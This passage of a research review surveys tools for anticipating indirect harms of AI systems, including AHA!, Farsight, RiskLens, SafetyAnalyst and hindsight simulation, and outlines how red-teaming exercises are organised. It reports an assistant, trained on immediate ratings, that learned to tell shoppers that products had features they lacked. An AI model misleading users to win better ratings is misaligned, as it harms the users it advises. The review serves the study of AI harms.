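Story writers choose their own subject, so they may all choose similar ones. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, spread the effort more evenly with a grid. AHA!, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", works as follows:

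1. The user describes an AI system and how people will use it, such as a system that recommends job applicants.
2. GPT-3 lists the stakeholders, including indirect ones such as an applicant's family or future applicants. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the list for hiring as a model for the others and corrected GPT-3's lists.
3. The stakeholders become the rows of a grid, and the ways in which the system can fail become its columns.
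4. For each cell, the program writes a vignette, the opening of a short story. It asks the reader to imagine being that stakeholder when that failure happens, and breaks off after "you may be harmed because".
5. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and GPT-3 complete the sentence. Each vignette gets three endings from the crowd and three from the model.

The columns combine four contrasts: whether the error is a false positive or a false negative, whether it happens once or repeatedly, whether it is egregious or of unspecified severity, and whether the vignette names a type of harm, such as financial strain, or leaves it open. A grid like this makes people consider combinations they tend to skip, such as what happens to a hiring manager when the system approves an unsuitable candidate.

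The researchers tried AHA! on five uses and collected 4,113 harms. They coded 7% of these as not meaningful, mostly because they made no sense. The crowd had written nearly two-thirds of that 7%. The standard was low, since even a far-fetched harm counted as meaningful if it was intelligible, harmful and relevant to the use. The researchers had also already rejected and replaced an average of about 40% of the crowd's answers.

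To compare the crowd with the model, they counted how many different kinds of harm each produced per stakeholder:

| Use | Crowd | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking employees' messages for toxic language | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating social media posts | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Screening job applicants | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Screening loan applicants | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
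| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.6 | 11.0 |

In the first row, the crowd and GPT-3 shared about 8.6 kinds of harm, while 5.1 came only from the crowd and 5.5 only from the model. Together they covered more kinds than either did alone, but this comparison favours the combined set, which has six endings per vignette while each separate set has three. Six endings from the crowd alone would also have produced more kinds of harm than three, and the study doesn't show how many more.

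The mix of harms is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the number of endings in the same way. GPT-3 wrote more about lost opportunities, poor service and well-being, while the crowd wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning portrayals of groups. The mix differed significantly in four of the five uses. GPT-3's prompt included a few harms the researchers wrote, which may have steered it. The model is also several generations old, and a current one might overlap with people more or less than GPT-3 did.

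### Why the wording for repeated errors made no difference

AHA! could in principle reveal harms that accumulate, because half its columns describe repeated errors. But the mix of harms did not differ significantly between one-time and repeated errors in any of the five uses.

The most likely reason is the wording. In the content moderation case, the one-time version began "If the system determines a post contains toxic language when it does not", and the repeated version changed "a post" to "posts". A crowd worker could easily miss this, and even a careful one might not take it to mean that the same person suffers the error repeatedly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest adding "often".

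The measure also captured cumulative harm poorly because it compared how endings were spread across broad categories, such as harm to well-being. Someone who loses one post and someone who gives up on a platform after losing fifty might both fall into the same category. A clearer test would state the number of errors, the period and who suffers them, then ask what has changed by the end. An opening such as "Your manager's assistant has described you as helpful in five reviews in a row" is more promising than one that relies on a plural noun to indicate repeated errors.

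### Adapting the grid to an assistant

All five uses in the AHA! experiments were classifiers, systems that sort cases into two groups. It is easy to say what it means for a classifier to be wrong about an applicant. In the promotion case, the assistant produces two polite reviews that match the manager's notes, and "false positive" has no obvious meaning. The columns have to describe what the assistant does, whether or not anyone would call it an error. Part of such a grid, with invented endings, might look like this:

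| You are | The draft turns a difference in wording into a difference in role | The draft reads well although the notes are thin |
|---|---|---|
| The second employee | You lose a promotion to somebody who did comparable work. | You never learn how little your manager noticed. |
| A panel member | You promote the weaker candidate and trust the same kind of review next year. | You take a confident tone for evidence. |
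| A newcomer to the team | Nobody trains you, because training others does not read as leadership. | Your first review describes a person your manager barely knows. |

The grid includes the newcomer directly because the newcomer has a row, whereas a futures wheel includes the newcomer only if somebody thinks of each event in between. The grid helps less with those events. Its bottom left cell pairs a draft review with an untrained colleague, and someone still has to write the scenario that connects them. Buçinca and colleagues also acknowledge that their version focuses on problematic behaviour by the system, so it can miss harms from a system that works as intended.

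### Farsight, for people who are still writing the prompt

In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) extended AHA! to applications of language models. They began by interviewing 10 people at Google who write prompts for such applications. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it said so. Farsight therefore appears beside the window where a person writes the prompt, and it takes up more of their attention only as they ask for more.

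Each time the user runs a prompt, Farsight turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares this with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database. An alert symbol shows how many reports are similar. If the user clicks it, a side panel opens with the headlines and some possible uses of the application, each with a possible harm. A language model generates the uses and harms, and labels each use as intended, high-stakes or misuse.

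The user can open a tree from the panel, with the application at the root and branches leading to the application's uses, the stakeholders in each use, and then the harms for each stakeholder. The model fills in a branch when the user clicks on it. The user can edit, delete or add entries and rate the severity of each harm. Blank entries show short questions, such as "increased labor?", to prompt further ideas.

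Wang and colleagues illustrate the tool with a fictional teacher who is building an assistant to comment on pupils' essays. The related news reports are mostly about pupils who cheat. The tree includes a more relevant harm, which is that pupils may miss out on personal feedback. The teacher then adds that checking the AI's comments might take longer than marking the essays, a harm the model had not generated.

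The example also shows that the alert is a poor measure of risk, because it counts how many past news reports resemble the prompt. It will flag a harmless prompt on a much-reported subject and miss a harmful one on a subject that journalists have ignored.

The main study had 42 participants from a large US technology company, half of them software engineers. It compared the full tool with existing resources for envisioning harm and with a reduced version, Farsight Lite. Farsight Lite has the alert and the side panel but no tree, and it lists only one direct stakeholder for each use.

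After using Farsight, participants were better at identifying the potential harms of a prompt on their own, and they found the tool more useful and usable than existing resources. The first result is more valuable because a tool that supplies harms could easily make people less inclined to think of their own, but the opposite seems to have happened here, at least in the short term.

Participants' comments also suggested that they had begun to think less about the model and more about the people who would use the application, and to consider indirect stakeholders and harms that lead to further harms. This is encouraging, but the comments don't show how many more indirect harms participants found or whether those harms were credible. The participants were also volunteers from one company, and the task prompted them to think about harm, which their ordinary work may not do.

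### RiskLens, which starts from past incidents

Farsight looks for reports whose text resembles the prompt. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) try to judge whether a past failure could recur in a new product. Their collection contains 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public record of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from the launch site Product Hunt.

GPT-4o first describes every product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the target users. RiskLens then scores each pair of a product and an incident:

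score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text · s + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they don't. The similarity of their written descriptions is *s*, each β is a weight learned in training, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The type of technology has the largest weight, 1.178, so a match multiplies the odds by about 3.2. For example, it would raise a pair's score from 0.30 to 0.58.

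To learn the weights, Tang and colleagues needed examples of relevant and irrelevant pairs, which GPT-4o also supplied. It rated 50,000 pairs from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as contextual relevance and logical coherence, and the average rating became the target score. The training pairs used the first 346 incidents, and RiskLens can rank later ones without further training.

For a new product, the system shows the five highest-scoring incidents. A language model then writes a scenario of how something related could happen in this product and suggests ways to prevent it. The user also sees ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and can change them.

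### What the 86.2% means

Tang and colleagues compared their RiskLens ranking with a simpler one that used only the similarity of the descriptions. For 50 products not used to train the ranker, they compared the two top-five lists position by position, leaving out four positions where both methods had picked the same incident. GPT-4o judged which incident was more relevant to the product, without being told which method had picked it. It chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2%.

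GPT-4o described the features, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so a ranker trained to reproduce its relevance scores should do well in this evaluation even if those scores are poor. As a check, one author judged 50 of the pairs and another verified the judgements, which agreed with GPT-4o's on 86% of the pairs. This shows that GPT-4o's judgements aren't unusual, though a check by people who had no part in building the system would be more convincing.

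RiskLens kept its advantage on newer products, where GPT-4o preferred it in 128 of 150 comparisons. Both results come from comparisons with a weak baseline. The study did not compare RiskLens with Farsight or AHA!, or with a current language model that could read a long list of incidents and choose from it. Tang and colleagues ruled out the last option because the whole collection would not have fit in the context window of the model available when they designed the system.

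One comparison that RiskLens lost shows how it can miss an indirect harm. The product was a business tool that monitors operations and prompts urgent action. RiskLens picked an incident about ChatGPT collecting users' conversations. The simpler method picked a case in which an insurer's AI system led to denials of care for patients who reportedly still needed it. GPT-4o preferred the insurer case because that system and the business tool both feed into decisions with serious consequences. The insurer case is about what people do with an output, but the shared features led RiskLens to the ChatGPT incident instead.

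Tang and colleagues later added 13 features based on user interviews, including the groups at risk, the mechanism of the failure, and how a harm spreads and how fast. The preference rate rose to 91.4%, but the judge was also using new criteria from the same interviews, so this rate isn't quite comparable with the earlier one. The feature weights are more informative. A match in deployment setting had a weight of 0.839, compared with 0.164 for how fast the harm spreads and 0.006 for how it spreads. RiskLens therefore still mostly finds incidents involving similar products. For an indirect harm, it would often be more useful to find incidents in which the harm followed a similar path.

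### Twenty-one users of RiskLens

The 21 people who tried the system were mostly graduate students and researchers with experience of AI. Each chose or invented a product, drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks, explored the recommended incidents, and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, clarity and confidence. They also said they had considered a broader range of risks and relied more on evidence (both 4.24 out of 5).

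The study had no control group, and only the participants rated their plans. People who spend an hour or more thinking about a product's risks would probably prefer their second plan to their first with any tool or none. The individual accounts are more persuasive. One participant's diagram grew from technical risks to ethical concerns and governance, and another said that the sources turned a "gut feeling" into a rating they could defend.

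That second participant also noticed that a generated scenario about users who share too much with an AI seemed disconnected from the privacy incident that was supposed to support it. Citing a real incident can make an invented scenario look better supported than it is. Tang and colleagues recommend that such tools clearly separate documented events from generated possibilities. This would help, but readers would still have to check whether the incident supports the scenario.

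### What each source of ideas adds

None of these studies compared scenarios from story writers, crowd workers, language models and past incidents for the same assistant, so any ranking of these sources would be a guess, though they do seem to have different weaknesses.

A team can ask people who know a setting for stories, because they can supply the details that a path to harm depends on. Someone who has sat on a promotion panel, for example, knows how long it spends on each review. This method is slow and fairly expensive. In the chatbot study, basic payments alone came to about $19 per story that contained something undesirable, excluding the cost of reading and coding. Crowd workers cost less per idea but, as AHA! shows, a large share of their answers may be unusable. They also know little about the setting unless the vignette describes it.

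A language model can fill every cell of a grid, including the dull ones, at almost no cost. It can also write a fluent account of how one event leads to another, even when the two have no real connection. Models are therefore good at widening a list and drafting scenarios, but someone with experience of the setting should then correct the drafts.

Past incidents have the great advantage of being real. In 2020, for example, the British government used an algorithm to set grades for cancelled school exams. About 40% of students received lower grades than expected, poorer students suffered most, and universities struggled with unexpected numbers of admissions. Buçinca and colleagues use the case to show how far the consequences of one system can reach. It is also a useful precedent for the performance reviews, although a search for "AI writing assistant" would probably miss it. In both cases,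 a distant institution selects people based on a summary they had no part in writing.

But incident databases contain only harms that somebody noticed and reported, and the employee who missed the promotion neither noticed the harm nor reported it. A team that relied on incidents alone would find only harms that are already visible.

### From inventing harms to reviewing them

When descriptions of harm are easy to generate, most of the work is deciding which harms matter. The AHA! experiments produced about 820 descriptions for each use. At half a minute each, one person would need nearly seven hours to read them, without looking anything up or discussing any of them.

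Buçinca and colleagues showed these harms to nine people with expertise in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. Each first brainstormed without help. All nine then found sensible harms in the AHA! results that they doubted they would have thought of, such as the stress on content moderators or the effect of a refused loan on mental health. Several also worried about the volume of results. One policy specialist said the real work would be going through them all to find what a team could act on. Another participant thought the quantity could be useful, because a list of 700 potential legal problems might persuade an executive to pay for more lawyers.

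Even a careful review misses some harms that deserve action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 800 generated harms deserve action, and that a reviewer recognises 80% of those but wrongly keeps 5% of the other 760. The shortlist then has 32 good entries and 38 poor ones, and leaves out eight harms that deserved action. Doubling the number of generated harms would double the reading, but would add few good entries if most of the new ones were repeats.

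The eight lost harms probably include indirect ones. A leaked password is easy to recognise as a harm from a one-line description, but "Newcomers receive less training" seems unrelated to the system until the reader knows how the system leads to it. One of the nine interviewees set aside the emotional harm to rejected job applicants as part of hiring in general. That may be right, depending on whether the system makes rejection worse or more frequent, but a reviewer with hundreds of entries to read has little time to consider this.

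Grouping similar entries shortens the list, and AHA! sorts its harms by stakeholder and type. But a heading such as "opportunity loss" covers harms that arise in different ways and need different remedies. Farsight limits the volume by having the user open one branch at a time. The user has to guess which branches are worth opening, and may miss indirect stakeholders on branches that look unpromising. RiskLens shows only five incidents by default, chosen by a ranking formula before a person reviews any.

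One interviewee wanted AHA! to indicate how severe each harm was, and another objected that the score would depend on someone's values. Buçinca and colleagues share this concern and advise caution about automating such priorities. But following this advice leaves prioritizing, the largest part of the work, to people who may have neither the time nor the training for it.

The interviewees also disagreed about when to use the tool. Some thought it would give a starting point to product teams that didn't know how to begin. Others wanted teams to think for themselves first, because a team given a ready-made list might consider only the harms on it. Buçinca and colleagues mainly recommend that teams think for themselves first and use AHA! afterwards as a check. This order also helps with the review, because a team that has already written a few harm paths knows what a complete one looks like and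 can more easily tell which generated entries are missing a step.

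## How can the consequences of a single answer be traced?

With the methods described so far, a team starts from a whole system and considers what it might do to people. The team can also start from one request, assume the assistant answers it, and work out who would gain or lose. Doing this by hand for thousands of requests would take too long, so researchers have language models do it.

### A tree of harms and benefits

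Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a system that decides whether a request is safe to answer by first listing what the answer could lead to. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the request and assumes that the assistant gives a helpful, specific answer.
2. It lists the stakeholders.
3. For each stakeholder, it lists harmful actions that could result, chosen from fixed categories such as deception or discrimination, and beneficial actions in its own words.
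4. For each action, it lists the effects on that stakeholder, chosen from 15 kinds of harm (such as death, lasting emotional change or financial loss) and 15 matching kinds of benefit.
5. It labels each effect for likelihood, extent and immediacy. Likelihood is low (under 30%), medium or high (over 70%). Extent is minor, significant, substantial or major. Immediacy is either immediate or downstream.

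Five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 18.5 million of these entries and labels for 18,901 prompts. Li and colleagues then used this data to train two small models, one to write the harms and one to write the benefits. For a harmful prompt, the trained models list an average of 15 stakeholders, 3.9 harmful actions per stakeholder and 3.6 effects per action, or roughly 210 harmful effects in total. They list about 90 harmful effects even for a harmless prompt.

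### The scoring formula

SafetyAnalyst adds up all the effects to get a harmfulness score, *H*:

H = Σ γ · W_action · W_likelihood · W_extent · W_immediacy

The sum runs over every effect of every action on every stakeholder. The terms are:

- **W_action** is a weight between 0 and 1 for the category of harmful action. It is −1 for every beneficial action, so benefits lower the score.
- **W_likelihood** is 1 for a highly likely effect and can be lower for the other two labels.
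- **W_extent** is 1 for a major effect and can be lower for lesser ones.
- **W_immediacy** is 1 for an immediate effect and can be lower for a downstream one.
- **γ** is a discount on benefits, and is 1 for harms. (The paper also uses γ for the downstream discount, which is easier to follow as part of W_immediacy.)

If *H* is above zero, the system classifies the request as unsafe. The system has 28 adjustable weights: 16 for categories of harmful action, five for the likelihood and extent of harms, five for the likelihood and extent of benefits, and the two discounts. Anyone can read the weights and change them. A service for children, for example, could raise the weight for sexual content.

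None of the 28 weights depends on the kind of effect. Financial loss and lasting trauma count equally if they come from the same category of action and have the same labels. Li and colleagues suggest that a business could raise the weight for financial loss, but there is no such weight, so the business would first have to add one.

### A small tree for the performance reviews

For the manager's request to turn rough notes into reviews, part of the tree might look like this, with invented weights:

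| Stakeholder and effect | Labels | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second employee loses a promotion through discrimination. | Medium, substantial, downstream | 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| A colleague hears about it and briefly worries about discrimination. | Low, minor, downstream | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5 | 0.01 |
| The manager saves a day's work. | High, significant, immediate | −1 × 1 × 1 × 1, with a benefit discount of 0.1 | −0.10 |

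The total is 0.11, so the system would classify the request as unsafe, mainly because of the promotion. The warning is reasonable, but refusing to help with the reviews would be a poor response.

Now suppose the model lists a hundred remote effects like the colleague's worry. Together they add 1.0, five times as much as the lost promotion, and raise the total to 1.10. Almost all of that total comes from effects that hardly matter. A hundred is realistic, since the trained models list about 90 harmful effects even for a harmless prompt. Because the formula adds effects without averaging them or removing near-duplicates, a wordier model also produces higher scores.

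A team could prevent this by giving unlikely effects almost no weight, as the fitted version of SafetyAnalyst does. Li and colleagues chose the weights that best separated 250 harmful prompts from 250 harmless ones. Low-likelihood effects and minor harms received weights near zero, while highly likely, immediate effects dominated the score. With these weights, the hundred worries would no longer affect the score, but a catastrophe with a 25% chance would barely affect it either, because it has the same "low" label as one with a chance of one in a million.

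The fitted weights are also a poor guide to how much delayed harm matters. They come from prompts that people or models had already labelled harmful or harmless, often because the request itself made the danger obvious. When Li and colleagues shuffled the immediacy labels at random, the system classified prompts about as well as before. In one test its score rose from 88.8 to 89.3, while shuffling the likelihood labels lowered it to 76.6. Classifying the test prompts evidently required little distinction between immediate and delayed harm.

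### What the classification results show

Li and colleagues compared SafetyAnalyst with existing safety filters on six sets of prompts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags. SafetyAnalyst averaged 81.2 out of 100, and the best specialised filter, WildGuard, averaged 71.7. GPT-4, which isn't a specialised filter and didn't build a tree, scored 81.6.

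The lead over WildGuard comes mostly from one large benchmark, SORRY-Bench, which supplies 55% of the prompts. WildGuard did better on four of the six sets. It is also faster, taking 0.22 seconds per prompt compared with 6.12.

The average also barely measures false alarms. Only the two WildGuardTest sets, which make up about 10% of the total, include safe prompts. A system that flagged every prompt would get a perfect F1 score on the other four sets and so average at least 89.8, higher than any system in the comparison. On the two WildGuardTest sets, WildGuard scored higher than SafetyAnalyst (91.7 against 90.9, and 85.5 against 79.6).

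Even perfect classification wouldn't show that the predicted consequences are real. A tree for a request to build a bomb could name the wrong victims and injuries and still give a high score, because the test checks only the final label. Language models can also classify many requests without considering consequences. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, found that models often judge requests by sensitive wording instead of likely outcomes.

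### How plausible people found the effects

Li and colleagues did check the contents of the trees, by asking 126 online workers whether individual entries were plausible or reasonable. These are the shares of positive ratings for the trained system's harm trees, leaving out people who were unsure:

| Entry | Positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder | 76.5% |
| Harmful effect | 54.4% |
| Extent | 70.0% |
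| Likelihood | 73.4% |
| Immediacy | 76.5% |

Li and colleagues describe this as broad agreement, which is fair for the labels, but raters found nearly half of the harmful effects implausible. The larger models that supplied the training data did better on harmful effects, with scores from 55.0% for GPT-4o to 72.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The check may have been unfair to indirect harms, because raters saw the request, the stakeholder and the effect, but not the action that was supposed to connect them. In the sample question, a user asks for a Chinese translation of a sentence about platform companies, and the predicted harm is "institutional harm" to investors in those companies. That prediction is probably far-fetched, but "a newcomer goes untrained" would look equally far-fetched to a rater who saw only a request for help with performance reviews.

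Li and colleagues also work through the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" It scores −0.05, just on the safe side. The largest harm in its tree is that people at risk of phishing suffer socially, for example through a damaged reputation. The model labels this harm as immediate and more than 70% likely. That would be absurd as a forecast of what happens when an assistant explains phishing, but more sensible if somebody has already committed fraud. A forecast of the harm from the answer would have to multiply the probabilities of all the steps, but the formula has no separate term for the chance that the answer leads anyone to commit fraud.

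The system can also miss serious harm. One test prompt asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months old, who can get botulism from it. The tree left out the physical harm to the babies, an indirect harm that takes only two steps after the answer: a parent reads the post and then feeds the baby honey.

### Following a chain of events

In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model trace how one effect of an answer could cause the next, whereas a SafetyAnalyst tree only connects an action to its effects. The model lists events that the answer could cause, then events that each of those could cause, and so on. It labels every event for likelihood, severity and time (days, months or years). The search stops at a set depth, or earlier if every event at the current level is unlikely. The model then picks the most likely and severe events,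 describes how they would affect particular groups of people, and uses these descriptions to rewrite the original answer.

For the performance reviews, one chain might be that the manager signs the two drafts, the panel compares them, an employee loses a promotion, and then nobody on the team wants to train newcomers. Listing these steps is more useful than stating only the effect, because someone who has sat on a promotion panel can say which step is wrong.

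The wording of an answer may not determine which chain of consequences follows. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content moderation service. If the service decides that a post breaks the rules, other services start imposing sanctions. Otherwise, the post spreads widely. If a model traces consequences from the text alone, its prediction of which components come next is a guess.

Sun and colleagues tested their method on 100 prompts that contain nothing openly harmful but could lead to harm if someone acted on the answer. The method identified the harmful cases more than 20% better than other methods. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, and a language model drafted the possible long-term consequences before human annotators decided on the labels. The test therefore partly measures whether a model predicts the same consequences as another model.

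Sun and colleagues also tried a disguised version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars detected official tests and reduced their emissions only during them. The user asked how to design such software, and the model's first answer explained how. After the simulation predicted investigations and public outrage, the model revised its answer to advise strongly against it. The researchers had removed names and dates to stop the model from recalling the case, but a model trained on years of news could easily recognise it anyway. The example shows that thinking about consequences can improve an answer, but it is weak evidence of foresight.

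Of the mistakes found in the simulated chains, 71.6% were causal inconsistencies and only 5.4% concerned timing. These are shares of the errors found, so they don't show how often a chain goes wrong, but they suggest that reviewers should spend most of their time checking whether each event would cause the next. Another model may not be much help with this. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which studies models that predict how a user or a tool will respond, reports that a model acting as judge could give high scores to meaningless predictions.

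### Judging an answer after its outcome

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. People usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they have to guess its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this distorts training in a predictable way, because the answer itself influences the guess and an assistant can get a better rating by making people too optimistic.

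Hindsight simulation is an alternative to rating an answer immediately. After the assistant answers, a language model simulates what the user does next and what comes of it. A person or another model sees this outcome before rating the answer. If the assistant makes a false promise about a product and the simulated purchase turns out badly, the promise does not raise the rating.

Liang and colleagues also show mathematically why a longer view helps. Suppose people value outcomes less the later they come, multiplying the value by *d* for each step of delay, and that the value of any one step can vary by at most *R*. If the evaluator sees *N* steps, the error in comparing two ways of answering is at most:

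d^(N+1) · R / (1 − d)

With *d* = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the limit falls from 9 at *N* = 0 to about 1.1 at *N* = 20 and 0.05 at *N* = 50. This result assumes that the steps the evaluator sees are accurate. It also shows the problem with stopping early, since a simulation that ends when the manager signs the reviews leaves out the promotion panel.

The experiments covered advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the assistant knows the features of three products, and the user needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution on a television. The user scores −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

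In simulations with one small model, Llama 2 7B, training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an actual score of −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the actual score to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use shopping assistants trained in the two ways, based on Llama 3 8B:

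| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally happy with the two assistants at the end of the conversation, so ratings collected only then would have shown no problem with the first one. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss harm, though the shoppers were choosing imaginary products for an assigned need and didn't spend their own money.

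### When the simulator is wrong

The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to help. In their main simulations, Liang and colleagues used a much larger model than the assistant, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the outcomes. When they used the small assistant's own model instead, the actual score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. They explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant can't gain by misleading the simulator.

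This argument addresses persuasion but not the simulator's blind spots. If a simulator always predicts that promotion panels will read carefully, the assistant is never penalised for a review that misleads a hurried panel. Training could then favour such reviews because they please the manager, even though the assistant has no way to deceive the simulator. The shopping experiments hardly test this, because the researchers' own product table recorded whether a television had 8K resolution, while no table records what a panel will conclude from a review.

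An accurate simulation can also leave out the comparison that matters. In one failure, a user wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two products had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the user bought it. The dishwasher had adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome looked fine, although the score was only 0.81 (770 ÷ 950). The user had no reason to regret the purchase because they never learned about the cheaper product.

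The second employee is in a similar position, because their loss doesn't appear in the manager's outcome. The manager finishes the reviews on time, the panel makes a decision, and everyone who used the assistant is satisfied. Hindsight simulation as tested measures the user's own benefit, so it would reward this answer. To catch the harm, the simulation would have to continue through the panel's decision, and someone would have to rate the result from the employee's point of view.

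### The same advice for different people

Tracing an answer's consequences also requires knowing something about the people who might act on it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this knowledge changes safety ratings. They collected answers to common questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

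OpenAI's o3 then rated every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once for each client. The ratings reflected how likely and severe the harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, which counts as safe. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers averaged about 3, or somewhat unsafe. For clients with medium vulnerability, the average rating dropped by about a point for health advice and stayed roughly the same for financial advice.

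A second experiment suggests that users can only partly fix this by describing their situation. The researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question and collected new answers. With more facts, the ratings for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. It made no significant difference whether the facts were those users ranked as most likely to mention or those professionals ranked as most relevant to safety, but the top five on the two lists were nearly the same. For health topics, they shared 4.5 facts on average.

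A model produced all these ratings, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check them against expert judgements. The model might lower its rating simply because a client's debts and illnesses sound worrying. But when it was given the profiles of clients with low vulnerability, its ratings stayed the same or rose. The direction of the result is therefore believable, but the two-point drop is a rough estimate.

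The same problem affects SafetyAnalyst, which takes only the request as input. "Turn these notes into reviews" carries little risk if a manager will use the reviews to prepare for a conversation, and much more if a panel will compare them with other reviews. Before tracing the consequences, a team should write down who will receive the answer and what they will use it to decide.

### Testing foresight against known effects

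Sun and colleagues compared predicted consequences with real events only in the Volkswagen case, which the model may have recognised. Some tests from 2026 check many predictions against known correct answers, though only in artificial or narrow settings. *MongoBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a database query will match, which can be checked by running the query. All four current models tested misjudged queries that combined certain pitfalls. The paper recommends running the query whenever this takes few resources and using the result unchanged. That is sensible for databases, but it doesn't help with consequences that can't be tested in advance, such as a promotion panel's decision.

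Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, come closer to social consequences by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, form alliances and fight. They save a game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, and let the changed and unchanged versions continue. The difference between the two versions shows what the change did, apart from some random variation. A model reads the history and predicts that difference. Its score for the size of the effects is:

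score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of no effect scores 0. If the real effect is 10 and the model predicts 25, the error is 15 and the score is −0.5.

Most of the 11 models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance. But nine of them scored below −0.3 on predicting the size of the effects in the main setting, which is worse than assuming that nothing would change. Their forecasts shifted too much, even in response to trivial changes included as placebos, which moved them as much as real changes did. A model given an expert manual and tools reached 0.13, and randomness in the game limits even an ideal predictor to about 0.39. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger ones have since come out.

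If models overreact in the same way when they trace an assistant's answer, they will fill the tree with effects that are too large, and a formula that adds them up will make the problem worse. A team could test for this with its own placebos, such as changing the font of the finished document in the performance-review request and building the tree again. If the predicted harms change as much as they do when the team adds a promotion panel, the tree doesn't reflect the consequences of the request.

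## What does red-teaming reveal about indirect harms?

The methods described so far produce predictions, while red-teaming tests the assistant itself. People or other models run the assistant and try to make it behave harmfully, so each success proves that the behaviour can occur. Red-teaming works less well for indirect harms, because red-teamers usually see only what the assistant does, and the harm comes later.

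### How an exercise runs

OpenAI has worked with outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how the company organises an exercise:

1. It chooses the areas to test and writes a question or hypothesis for each: what could go wrong, for whom, and who or what would cause it.
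2. It recruits people to suit those areas. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science and cybersecurity. For DALL-E 3, they included misinformation and biased images.
3. It decides which version the testers get. An early model without safeguards shows what the model can do, but not how the product will behave. The released product shows that exactly, but by then the public is using it too.
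4. It gives testers instructions, which may leave them free to explore or set out particular risks and ways to record them.
5. Testers probe the model and adapt to its answers. They usually record each prompt and answer with a category, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating.
6. The company compares the findings with its policies. If no policy covers a finding, it decides whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.
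7. It publishes a selection of the results and may turn the testers' prompts into automated tests for later models.

The sixth step is useful for finding harms that nobody had listed. People testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it replied. Ahmad and colleagues connect this with fraud and impersonation, which would harm somebody outside the conversation. The testers could still notice the problem because they could hear it in the model's replies.

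Nobody can spot the unfair promotion in the same way. OpenAI's sample question on bias mentions decisions about hiring, education and credit, so a tester might well try performance reviews. But the harm shows only when somebody compares two reviews and the notes behind them, and that comparison is awkward to record as one prompt with one answer. Ahmad and colleagues expect that documentation will have to change as conversations get longer and models use more tools.

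### Experts, the public and other models

Expert testers can recognise a dangerous answer that a lay person would miss, and they need to know more as models improve. They are also expensive, and some have research or business interests that benefit from early access to a model.

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue for public exercises as well. They say a company's own testers may be too alike and may favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users would name. They describe three exercises from late 2024. The first was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. The 30 highest scorers formed the pool for the second, which tested office software at a security conference. The third took place in Singapore and online, with participants from across Asia.

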